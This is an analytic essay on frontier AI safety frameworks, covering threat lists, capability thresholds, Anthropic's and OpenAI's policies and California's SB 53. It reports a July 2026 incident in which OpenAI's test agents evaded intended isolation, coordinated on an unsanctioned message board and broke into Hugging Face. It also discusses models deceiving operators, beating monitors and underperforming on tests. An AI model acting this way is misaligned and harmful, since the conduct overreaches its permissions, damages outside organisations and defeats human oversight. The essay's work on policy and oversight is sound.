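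### The contrast with reactors and aircraft

Engineers in some industries can come much closer to a finished list. Jackson and colleagues trace the engineers' method to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Its analysts drew fault trees, which start from a disaster such as damage to the reactor core and work back to the component failures, human errors and outside events that could combine to cause it. They also drew event trees, which start from a fault and branch forward according to whether each safety system works. With a probability for every branch, analysts can calculate the probability of the disaster.

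A reactor has known parts and one purpose, so engineers can specify and bound the ways it can fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that this is not true of the most advanced AI systems, which have general abilities and operate in open-ended environments. Errors can also be hard to see in these systems' outputs.

An incomplete list has a predictable effect on any estimate of total risk. If R is the expected harm from all the ways a system could cause damage, then, as long as analysts count each pathway once,

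R = R(listed) + R(unlisted) ≥ R(listed)

so even a perfect estimate for every listed threat gives only a lower bound. Workshop participants thought that many current methods produce lower bounds of this kind. A lower bound can help a developer find the most important pathways or decide which of two safeguards prevents more harm. It cannot show that a system is safe enough to release.

Nobody has an objective criterion for when a set of scenarios is sufficient. Even in cybersecurity, which has established catalogues of attacks, scenarios cover only some of the threats, and loss of control has no historical cases to draw on. Waiting would provide more incidents to learn from, but some might be the disasters the framework was supposed to prevent.

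Jackson and colleagues review a proposal by Wisakanto and colleagues that tries to make the search more systematic. Assessors work from a taxonomy of a system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it can reach and act upon, and the areas of life it can affect, rather than from familiar disaster scenarios. They examine how each aspect could lead to harm and how the aspects interact. This should reveal combinations that no existing scenario describes, although assessors can still miss a danger that depends on an aspect outside the taxonomy.

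### Counting the tests

A grid of this kind also gives a rough idea of how much testing a comprehensive framework would need. Take the 23 subdomains of 2024 and, purely for illustration, three kinds of model (a chatbot, a coding model and an agent that operates other software) and four kinds of deployment (inside the company, in a public app, through other businesses' products, and as weights that anyone can download). This gives

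23 × 3 × 4 = 276

cells, or 288 with the current 24 subdomains. Suppose that each cell needs its own test, that each test has a 99% chance of being valid, and that the tests succeed or fail independently. The chance that all 276 are valid is then 0.99²⁷⁶, or about 6%. On these assumptions a complete framework is a very long way off.

The assumptions are too pessimistic, because the cells are not independent. If a coding model can find serious flaws in software, that result matters for all four kinds of deployment, even if the safeguards differ. Good protection against the theft of model weights reduces every kind of misuse that would start with stealing them. Abilities also tend to rise together, so a result in one cell is evidence about its neighbours. Jackson and colleagues say, for example, that a model useful for writing malware is probably also useful for evading detection.

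Some threats do not need a test of the model. The repository's subdomains include environmental harm, which can be partly measured with an electricity meter, and "governance failure", which is a fault in institutions. Evaluating a model could not establish whether regulators are keeping up. This counts against the premise that every threat in a complete framework needs a sound test, at least if "test" means an evaluation of an AI system.

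Dependence between cells is also a weakness, because when one safeguard serves many cells, its failure exposes all of them at once. Threats can also combine, and the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of threats. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n items, so 10 items make 45 pairs and 276 cells make 37,950. Most of these pairs will be harmless, but the grid does not show which ones matter. A drafter could therefore cover the cells with far fewer than 276 tests and still miss a dangerous combination.

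### Why companies list only a few dangers

Companies do not try to fill the grid. The Frontier Model Forum argues that safety frameworks are most valuable for risks with four features:

- The model adds to the danger, compared with existing tools such as search engines.
- The harm could be severe and widespread, with many casualties or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars.
- There is a credible path to that harm, even if it is unlikely.
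- The harm could be instantaneous or irreversible once it starts.

The Forum sees a consensus emerging on the areas that most frameworks already cover, from biological weapons to autonomous AI. It says that many developers have ordinary policies for other risks, and that a framework adds scrutiny where those policies may be inadequate. A short list also lets a company focus its limited testing on the areas where a mistake would do the most harm. Regulators make their own lists of risks, as in the EU's code of practice.

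OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the version in force during the events of July 2026, applies five criteria before OpenAI fully tracks a danger. Four resemble the Forum's. The other requires the danger to be "measurable", meaning that OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for severe harm. This strongly supports the blogger's claim that frameworks depend on evaluations, because OpenAI has written that dependence into its rules. This requirement also makes coverage look better than it is, because a company that lists only dangers it can test for will have a test for every danger on its list.

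OpenAI puts some dangers that fail the criteria into "Research Categories" and promises to develop threat models and tests for them. In 2025 these included nuclear and radiological weapons, deliberate underperformance in tests, and long-range autonomy (the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction).

A short list of extreme risks leaves out harms that build up slowly or spread thinly across society. Slattery and colleagues think that several leading companies' plans address relatively few risks. The subdomains they list include emotional dependence on AI, the loss of a shared view of reality and the concentration of power. The Forum's first criterion tends to exclude such harms because it is based on what one model adds. For example, if a hundred products each make people slightly more dependent, no single release looks dangerous.

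Supporters of the short list can answer that slow harms leave time for ordinary policy and law to respond, and that a pause in development is a strange remedy for a gradual decline in the quality of jobs. This is a reasonable defence of a framework for catastrophes, provided somebody deals with the slower harms elsewhere. The defence does not cover harms that are both slow and permanent. OpenAI's criteria would admit these in principle, since a harm with no feasible remedy counts even if it is not immediate. But a gradual concentration of power would probably still fail the requirement that OpenAI can measure it.

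### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI found that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. It had been testing them on a hacking benchmark with their usual refusals reduced, and it called the incident unprecedented. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack lasting several days that the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. According to the report on METR's website, roughly 1,200 agents communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them all.

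OpenAI's framework came close to predicting this 15 months earlier. Its entry for the "High" level of cyber capability warns about models that also have long-range autonomy and could bypass monitoring or sandboxing, the isolation meant to confine a program. Such models, it says, could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks. The entry lists the general danger, though it does not describe a large group of agents attacking an outside company during a test.

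The framework also had a threshold for cyber risk, the High level, which a model reached if it could, for example, automate a complete cyber operation against a reasonably well-defended target. The warning's other condition, long-range autonomy, was only a Research Category and had no settled threshold. This became a practical problem in February 2026, when GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model to reach High. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026), safety experts claimed that OpenAI had failed to apply the required safeguards against misalignment, that is, against a model acting contrary to its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred together with long-range autonomy, and that the model had not demonstrated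 such autonomy. Fortune adds that the models in the July incident reportedly operated independently for days, which would seem to meet the autonomy condition.

The prescribed response also had a gap, since the framework required safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" and it is unclear whether a test run counts. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary from April 2025, had praised OpenAI for including misalignment during internal use but called the planned safeguards inadequate. In August 2026, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and major training runs and had not covered every run in which models used tools. OpenAI now plans to revise the framework.

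So the break-in is weak evidence that drafters cannot foresee new threats. OpenAI had foreseen most of this threat, but had tied its response to an ability it could not yet measure and to a stage of use that might not include testing. The blogger's argument explains the unmeasured ability quite well, but not the other gap, which OpenAI could have closed in 2025 by extending the requirement to cover test runs. The framework described coordination between agents least well, and 93% of the repository's documents leave that subject out.

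### A standing duty to look

Defenders of early frameworks can accept that no list is complete and require companies to keep looking for new threats. The Frontier Model Forum describes companies that study how people use released models and consult experts in areas not on their current list. OpenAI promises in its framework to review its tracked categories periodically, or when it learns significant new information. A stricter version could set fixed review dates, require a written reason for each threat the company decides not to add, and include incident reports in the reviews.

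A duty to search for new threats can guarantee that somebody looks at set intervals and that outsiders can later check what the company knew, but not that the search finds anything. Statisticians can estimate how much a search is missing. If reviewers sort n incidents into types, and f of those types have occurred exactly once, the chance that the next incident will be of a new type is roughly f/n. With 500 incidents and 25 types seen once, the chance is about 5%. But the estimate holds only if future incidents arise in the same way as past ones, which new AI abilities can change, and it does not measure how bad the new type will be.

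Noticing a threat also does not guarantee that anyone acts on it. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the break-in. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

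OpenAI now expects its on-call teams to pause an activity if monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The teams don't need to know what kind of threat they face, so the rule can work for dangers that no framework lists. But it still depends on detectors that look for particular kinds of behaviour, such as unauthorised access and data theft. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

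A standing duty works best against harms that develop slowly, because they leave traces that reviewers can find. The Forum says the extreme risks in company frameworks typically lack adequate warning signs, so a periodic review may come too late for them. Yet the Forum also suggests using its four features to decide whether a newly found risk belongs in a framework, and most slow harms would not qualify. A drafter who wants the duty to be useful for slow harms would have to refer those harms elsewhere, such as to the company's ordinary risk policy or a regulator.

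## How capability thresholds work when tests are uncertain

Once a framework lists a threat, its drafters have to set a threshold for it and decide what a developer should do when a test can't show whether a model has reached that threshold. That decision depends not only on the test result but also on how likely the danger seemed beforehand, how burdensome the safeguards are, and who has to prove what. Drafters can settle much of this before the tests improve. The argument for waiting depends on the assumption that test results alone determine each decision, which would leave a framework with nothing to prescribe when a test is inconclusive.

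### Compute, capability and risk

A framework can set thresholds for compute, capability or risk. A compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train a model. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. A risk threshold is a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes compute as a very rough proxy for capability, and capability as an imperfect proxy for risk. Quantities closer to actual harm are harder to measure.

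Training compute is easy to measure because a developer can count the arithmetic operations and forecast the total before training starts. The European Union's AI Act classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk, and a 2023 American executive order, since revoked, set reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10²⁶. Neither threshold requires anyone to test how a model behaves. But models trained with equal compute can have different capabilities, so Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter to identify models that deserve closer scrutiny.

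A capability threshold requires evaluations, which have problems with task choice and elicitation. Even a perfect evaluation would leave out how many people want to cause the harm, how skilled they are, and how well society can defend itself. A risk threshold requires estimates of those things as well. Other industries already set risk thresholds. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. For risks in between, a common rule requires operators to keep reducing them until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

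Koessler and colleagues think that risk estimates for AI are too unreliable to determine decisions. They advise companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds. Analysts link the two kinds of threshold through threat modelling.

A capability threshold can be badly wrong even when the test beneath it is excellent, because the right threshold also depends on how many groups are attempting attacks. Intelligence services have to estimate that number, since evaluating the model can't reveal it. Suppose that 200 groups attempt a certain kind of attack each year and that each has a 0.1% chance of success, which makes one success every five years on average. If a government will accept one additional success every ten years, a model may raise each group's chance to 0.15%, so the threshold is an uplift of 1.5 times. If 2,000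 groups are trying, the same tolerance allows an uplift of only 1.05 times.

### Choosing a risk tolerance

A risk tolerance is the amount of expected harm, or the probability of a given harm, that a decision-maker will accept. Whether a system stays within that level is a question of fact, but choosing the level requires value judgements that better evaluations would inform but not settle. Two officials can agree that a release adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of disaster and still disagree about allowing it, because one gives more weight to the medicines the model might help discover. According to Koessler and colleagues, whoever sets the level has to weigh harms against benefits and decide how far the cost of safeguards should count and how to treat uncertainty about all of these.

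Regulators can set a risk tolerance before anyone can test against it directly. A single aircraft would need about 114,000 years to fly a billion hours, so engineers instead use the failure rates of a design's parts and backups to calculate whether it meets the aviation limit. That method does not carry over to general-purpose AI models. A government could adopt aviation's limit for AI now to express how much it cared about safety, but inspectors would have no reliable way to enforce it.

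The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. The first is that acceptable harms and risk thresholds are undefined. The committee wants the Government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. According to SCL, a British association for technology law, ministers would set the limits, the AI Security Institute would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the requirements. The regulator would have legal powers to pause high-risk training and to delay or prohibit deployment. The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session.

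Companies currently make most of these decisions themselves. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that they apply different safety thresholds and judge whether their own systems meet them. The committee's proposal would take the value judgement away from companies, which profit when it is lenient. Koessler and colleagues also consider regulators the most legitimate actors to set risk thresholds, but they encourage companies to start experimenting with them in the meantime.

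Ministers may prefer not to name a number, since doing so would mean admitting that some harm is acceptable. After the committee reported, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for international agreement on four "guardrails". Those listed in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* include that AI does what people want and that people can step in when it goes wrong. These aims don't specify how often a failure would be tolerable. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, and these may bring the aims closer to something a regulator could check.

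Advocates of quantitative tolerances have a good argument for fixing the limit early, because a company that sees its results first has a strong incentive to decide they are acceptable. A common unit, such as expected deaths, would also show whether a framework is much stricter about one threat than another. But Koessler and colleagues admit that a numerical limit creates an incentive to produce low estimates, and an estimate that rests largely on judgement is easy to push down. They therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions for now, without determining them.

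### Anthropic's if-then commitments

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has been the main practical trial of capability thresholds. Anthropic wrote it in September 2023 around if-then commitments. If a model exceeded a certain level of ability, the company would introduce a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3 mainly addresses chemical and biological weapons in the hands of people with fairly modest resources and expertise.

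When it announced version 3.0 of the policy in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that earlier versions had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it was harder to specify the right safeguards for models several generations away. It had hoped to define the later levels as it learned more.

The detailed part of Anthropic's policy worked the first time it was applied to uncertain test results. In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards because, according to Holden Karnofsky, it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Karnofsky had worked with METR on the original idea of such policies and later led the rewrite at Anthropic. No test had shown that a model had crossed the threshold, but Anthropic had resolved to treat doubt as a reason for protection. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling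 evidence that the risk was high.

The safeguards included classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. Anthropic reports that ASL-3 was feasible at a reasonable cost. Karnofsky believes that without something very much like the policy, the company would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Many departments with other priorities had to cooperate, and a publicly declared goal gave them a reason to do so.

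The thresholds achieved less outside Anthropic. The company had hoped that reaching one would persuade other developers and governments that the danger was real, but it ended up in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models had enough biological knowledge to pass most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could not argue convincingly that the risk was low. Passing them was not strong evidence of high risk either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out more, but it describes those results as ambiguous too, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

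### The biology trial

A randomised trial published in the same month shows how hard it can be to get a clear answer even from a direct test. It enrolled 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks related to making a virus, some with access to AI models from mid-2025 and the rest with only the internet. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without it.

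If the groups were about equal in size, those percentages represent roughly four people and five people, so one or two more successes in the lower-scoring group could have reversed the order. The researchers also pooled the results of the individual tasks, which gave them more successes to count. They estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI making novices anywhere from about a quarter less likely to succeed to more than two and a half times as likely.

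What this result means for a framework depends on the limit the framework sets. If it required safeguards at a tenfold uplift, the trial would be fairly reassuring about the models it tested. If the limit were 1.5 times, as in the invented case above, the trial would leave it almost entirely unclear whether those models had reached it. A larger trial would help. By the standard formula, researchers would need about 630 participants, four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. But a larger trial would probably take longer, and its results would still describe the models that were available when it began.

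### Why Anthropic loosened the policy

Anthropic gave three reasons for restructuring the policy, one of which was ambiguous measurement. Another was that governments had come to emphasise competitiveness and economic growth, and federal discussion of AI safety in the United States had made little progress. The third was that a single company might be unable to meet the requirements at the higher levels. Anthropic cites a report on protecting model weights from theft by RAND, an American research organisation. RAND judged its highest security standard, which is meant to stop priority operations by the most capable cyber forces, "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that it could easily comply, but decided this would defeat the policy's purpose.

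Karnofsky adds reasons from inside Anthropic. People worked urgently on ASL-3 because its goals were ambitious but mostly achievable, while the goals for ASL-4 were so daunting and abstract that the urgency disappeared. He also felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, because finding that they had them would have required Anthropic to slow down or stop alone. He does not think the company made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove that pressure. He doubts that a pause by one company would do much good while the evidence is unclear, because competitors would welcome it and the public would probably see it as a false alarm.

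Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. A "roadmap" sets public goals that are not hard commitments, and the company will grade itself on them. It will also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, describing its models' abilities, the threats and the safeguards together. Anthropic has dropped the idea of delaying development or deployment for as long as it takes to meet its safety targets.

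Better tests would have solved only part of this problem. Even if a test had proved that a model needed ASL-4 safeguards, Anthropic might have been unable to meet the security requirements, and its rivals would have kept developing their own models. The state of measurement did matter, because a clear result might have persuaded governments to act, as the company originally hoped. But Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, three months before Anthropic activated ASL-3, which suggests that the later ambiguity over biology did not prompt it. These explanations deserve some caution because they come from the company that gained freedom from the new policy and the person who led the rewrite. Still, neither attributes the change simply to immature tests.

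### When a weak test is good enough

An invented example shows why the same uncertainty can undermine one commitment but not another. Suppose experts think there is a 20% chance that a new model has crossed a threshold. A test detects 80% of models that have crossed it and wrongly flags 30% of those that have not.

Out of 1,000 such models, 200 have crossed the threshold. The test correctly flags 160 of them and wrongly flags 240 of the other 800, so a model that tests positive has a 160 in 400, or 40%, chance of having crossed. The test clears the remaining 600 models, of which 40 have crossed, so the chance after a negative result is 6.7%. By most standards this is a poor test, since more than half of its alarms are false and it misses one in five of the models that have crossed.

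Whether it is good enough depends on the price of the safeguards. Let L be the harm that they would prevent if the model has crossed the threshold, and C their cost. If p is the probability that it has crossed, the safeguards are worth having when

p × L > C, or p > C/L

With L set at 100, the expected cost per model, counting both safeguards and harm, is:

| Cost of safeguards (C) | Worth having when p is above | Always apply them | Apply them after a positive result | Never apply them |
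|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 5 | 6 | 20 |
| 20 | 20% | 20 | 12 | 20 |
| 50 | 50% | 50 | 24 | 20 |

When the safeguards cost 5, they are worth applying if the chance of danger is above 5%. A negative result still leaves a 6.7% chance, so the developer should apply them whatever the test shows, and would do slightly worse by following the test. When the safeguards cost 20, the test is useful because following it cuts the expected cost from 20 to 12. When they cost 50, even a positive result does not make danger likely enough to justify them.

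The test can change the decision only if the break-even probability lies between 6.7% and 40%. A weaker test has a narrower range, and an uninformative one has no range, because the probability stays at 20% whatever the result. Even with an uninformative test, a framework can require safeguards for every model in a class, which a compute threshold could define, if the burden is small compared with the harm. Poor measurement blocks a rule when the response is so burdensome that people will accept it only after a reliable warning, and no reliable warning exists.

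This fits Anthropic's experience quite well. ASL-3 safeguards had a moderate cost and the possible harm was very large, so doubt about whether a model had reached the threshold was enough to justify them. But the higher levels could have required the company to stop developing its most advanced models. Acting alone also prevents less harm. If a measure is worthwhile above a 5% probability of harm when every developer adopts it, and one company can prevent only a tenth of that harm, the company's break-even point rises to 50%. Better evaluations would not lower that point, but an agreement among developers or a law could. The difference between acting alone and acting together also helps explain why Anthropic decided to keep one list of safeguards for itself and another for the industry.

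Rules can require less burdensome responses on weaker evidence. Koessler and colleagues point out that crossing a limit could oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more thorough tests, without stopping the project. If notification imposes a burden of 1 on the scale above and prevents a fifth of the harm, it is worth doing at any probability above 5%. A drafter could require notification when there is doubt, safeguards when the danger is plausible, and a pause only when the evidence is strong.

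The 20% starting estimate is the least certain number in the example. Someone who began at 5% would put the chance of danger at about 12% after a positive result and 1.5% after a negative one. The test would then decide whether that person applied safeguards costing 5, although it made no difference for the original experts. People can thus agree about the quality of a test and the cost of safeguards and still want different rules. A framework that lets the developer choose the starting estimate also gives the developer much of the control over the decision.

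### Objections to existing thresholds

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours halting development of the most advanced AI, objects that if-then commitments demand unreasonable confidence. A developer who continues until a test shows danger relies on the test to detect it in time. For a catastrophe that would end human civilisation, the break-even probability might be 0.1% or lower. In the example above, a negative result would then justify going ahead only if the test detected more than 99.7% of models that had crossed the threshold. Nobody can demonstrate that detection rate for the loss of control over AI.

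The objection is strong against a framework that relies on tests to permit development despite such a danger, but it doesn't justify having no rule until the tests improve. If the tests are too weak and the stakes are that high, weighing the risks favours stopping, as MIRI prefers. A critic of MIRI would have to argue that the catastrophe is much less likely than MIRI assumes, or that a halt would be more harmful or less effective.

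Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, agrees in his review of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, that the model had not reached CB-2, the higher of the company's biology thresholds. But he cannot tell what result would have shown that it had. In one exercise, graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the participants' submissions without the model, up from 8.4 days for the earlier Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The numbers rise with each model, and Anthropic then decides whether they are high enough to meet the threshold. Mowshowitz thinks most of these decisions are good, but he is not convinced the method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. He raises the same question about the threshold for fully autonomous cyber operations.

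Drafters could fix much of this without a scientific advance by stating beforehand which results would trigger the threshold and which would count as inconclusive, even if they had to choose the cut-off by judgement. Some cut-offs would turn out to be wrong, and the company would have to revise them in public. Karnofsky also warns that rigid commitments can push people to satisfy the wording at the expense of its purpose. But a threshold with no stated trigger cannot constrain a company that does not want to find it has crossed it.

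Anthropic's threshold for AI research is numerical, but there was still a dispute over whether AI had doubled the pace of AI progress at the company. A few days before the release, METR estimated that AI was accelerating research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and potentially by up to 3 times, though this estimate concerned a later internal model. Mowshowitz also cites an estimate that the rate of progress was 1.88 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. When the analysts refitted their statistical model 100 times, they got 2 or more in 32 cases.

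Anthropic said it did not believe that using the model internally had doubled its pace of progress. Mowshowitz replied that nobody could rule out a doubling on this evidence. They can both be right because they apply different standards of proof. If a framework requires safeguards once a doubling is more likely than not, a doubling in 32 cases in 100 would not trigger them. The same figure would clearly trigger them if the framework requires safeguards unless the developer can confidently rule out a doubling. A framework that sets a limit of "2 times" must therefore also specify whether the developer needs to show that the limit has been crossed or that it hasn't, and with how much confidence.

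The dispute was about current models, but the threshold applied if Anthropic could "observe or expect" the specified acceleration. The day after the release, in an update to its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. It also acknowledged that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened. A rule that counts expectations can take effect before a test shows that the threshold has been met, which is useful when measurement lags behind capabilities. But it also relies on forecasts by the company that would face the consequences of meeting the threshold.

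### Reversing the burden of proof

If tests cannot show that a model is dangerous, a framework can still require the developer to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case begins with a main claim, such as "releasing this model to the public will not meaningfully help anyone build a biological weapon". The developer divides this into smaller claims, supports each with evidence, and answers the obvious objections, and a reviewer then looks for the weakest part of the argument.

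Version 3.0's industry-wide recommendations use safety cases instead of fixed lists of safeguards for the higher capability levels. Karnofsky says this is because people understand ASL-3 protections well enough to list them but know much less about what more capable models will need. He compares the approach to US drug regulation, where a company must cover certain topics but can choose how to make its case. A regulator can therefore require a safety case before anyone knows what a good one will contain.

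Because of this reversal, an inconclusive test stops a developer from proceeding under a safety case, but not under an if-then commitment that waits for proof of danger. Suppose a regulator accepts a release without extra safeguards only if the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is below 5%. After a negative result on the test in the example, that chance is still 6.7%, so the developer doesn't qualify. It could add the safeguards, or improve the test until it detects 86% of models that have crossed, which would lower the chance to 4.8%. A negative result on a second test of the same quality would lower it to 2%, but only if the tests fail independently. Two tests that use the same weak elicitation method will tend to miss the same models.

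A developer can make a safety case without establishing an upper bound on a model's skill, which is what current evaluations are worst at providing. The developer assumes that the model has the dangerous ability and argues that nobody can use it. This requires showing that the filters withstand determined users, that thieves cannot take the weights, and that staff with wider access do not misuse the model. Each claim needs its own tests, and failing to find a jailbreak does not show that none exists.

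Still, it is often worthwhile to rely on safeguards instead of on evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A developer that finds a flaw in a filter after release can usually repair it, but it cannot easily remove an ability that it has underestimated. Some evidence for safeguards also comes from ordinary records, such as who has access to the weights and how quickly staff respond to an alert. These advantages disappear when anyone can download the weights, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot recall the copies. The case that such a model is safe has to rest on its lack of ability, or on protections elsewhere in society.

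The concession is harder to make for loss of control. If the developer assumes that a model is able and willing to deceive its operators, it has to show that monitoring and containment would hold against an adversary that may know how they work. If it argues instead that the model has no such tendency, it has to rely on tests that the model may recognise as tests. A strict reviewer might reject every such case at present, which would effectively ban the systems concerned, while a lenient one might accept a well-written argument with little evidence. The regulator would have to decide how much doubt to tolerate, and that decision belongs to the same people who set the risk tolerance.

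## Requirements that do not rest on measuring capabilities

The main reply to the argument for waiting is that some requirements do not depend on measuring capabilities. A company can secure the weights of a model whose abilities it has badly misjudged, and it can report a break-in before anyone knows which ability made it possible. Much of a framework can consist of process requirements, which are duties to carry out and document an activity without specifying its result. Legislators can write these before capability tests mature, because inspectors check compliance in contracts, access logs and meeting minutes.

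Commonly proposed requirements that do not depend on measuring capabilities include securing model weights, publishing the framework, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers, giving outside evaluators access, and naming a person responsible for risk. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, addresses all of these, though some only to a limited extent.

### Six duties and how to check them

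Model weights are files, so protecting them is a computer security problem. An inspector can count the people who are able to copy them, read the logs of who did, and hire a team to try to steal a decoy. SB 53, reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders and outsiders. A failed theft doesn't prove that the weights are secure, just as a failed jailbreak doesn't prove that a model is safe, because another team might have succeeded. But much of the inspection concerns plain facts, such as who holds a key. Capability matters when a framework raises security requirements in steps, because someone must decide which step a model has reached. Setting one minimum for every model above a compute threshold avoids that decision.

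Checking whether a developer has published a framework takes no technical expertise. SB 53 lists ten topics that a framework must address. The developer must review the document every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe the kind of information removed and why, and keep the full text for five years so that an investigator can later compare the two versions. The investigator needs internal records, or someone who has seen them, to find out whether the published text is true.

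Incident reporting depends on a good definition of an incident. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Investigators can check compliance by comparing a company's internal alerts with the reports it filed. But the definition covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer would therefore have no duty to report the theft of a dangerous model's weights until someone had been harmed.

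The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 might not have qualified either. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A lawyer could argue either way about whether this covers agents that coordinated on an unsanctioned message board during a hacking test. Legislators could remove most of this doubt without better evaluations by making any theft of weights and any unauthorised entry into another organisation's systems reportable.

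Whistleblower protection is part of employment law. An inspector can check compliance by reading contracts for clauses that forbid disclosure and confirming that staff have received notice of their rights. SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. These rules protect only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who finds a problem outside her work must rely on California's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces the narrow eligibility to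 late amendments.

An inspector can check outside evaluators' access by asking them what they saw, how long they had, and who could stop them from publishing. SB 53 requires large developers to describe their approach to using outside evaluators and to state, in the report that accompanies each new model, to what extent those evaluators took part. It doesn't require developers to use them.

It is easy to check whether a company has made someone responsible for risk, but a job title doesn't show that the person can stop a release. Better evidence would be who sets that person's pay, who can dismiss them, and whether records show that they have delayed a launch. SB 53 requires developers to describe their internal governance practices but not to appoint a risk officer.

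### When regulating management works

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) explains when a government should rely on duties of this kind. A government can intervene at three stages of a company's work. Technology-based rules prescribe equipment or methods, and performance-based rules prescribe results, such as a maximum level of emissions. Management-based rules apply at the planning stage and require the company to analyse its own hazards, write a plan to control them and, usually, follow it.

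The choice of rule depends on how easily the government can measure results and how uniform the industry is. Where results are easy to measure, performance rules work well because each company can find its own least costly way to comply. Where companies run similar operations with stable technology, the government can identify a good method and require it. Management-based rules make most sense where neither condition holds.

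Food safety is one of their cases. American meat inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, a method called "poke and sniff" that is poor at detecting microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began to require meat and poultry companies to chart their production process, identify the points where they could control a hazard, and set a limit for each. Companies choose the limits and procedures themselves, but they must monitor the limits, correct any breach and keep records. Inspectors may examine the plan and the records. An AI framework has much the same parts, but its limits apply to a model's abilities rather than to, say, the temperature of a cold store.

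Advanced AI fits the theory fairly well. No test measures the chance that a release will lead to catastrophe, and any technical design a regulator prescribed today might soon be obsolete. The leading developers resemble one another at any given moment, but Coglianese and Lazer count an industry as uniform only if its technology also stays stable over time.

The theory also assumes that companies can work out how to reach the public goal more easily than the government can, which is less certain for AI. The assumption holds for a meat processor, which has well-established ways to kill the bacteria it finds. An AI company that finds signs of deception in its model may not know how to remove the deception. A requirement to plan then produces a list of research projects, which is roughly what Stelling and colleagues found in companies' writing about loss of control. Management-based rules are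 therefore better suited to securing model weights than to controlling a deceptive model, even though both are hard to measure.

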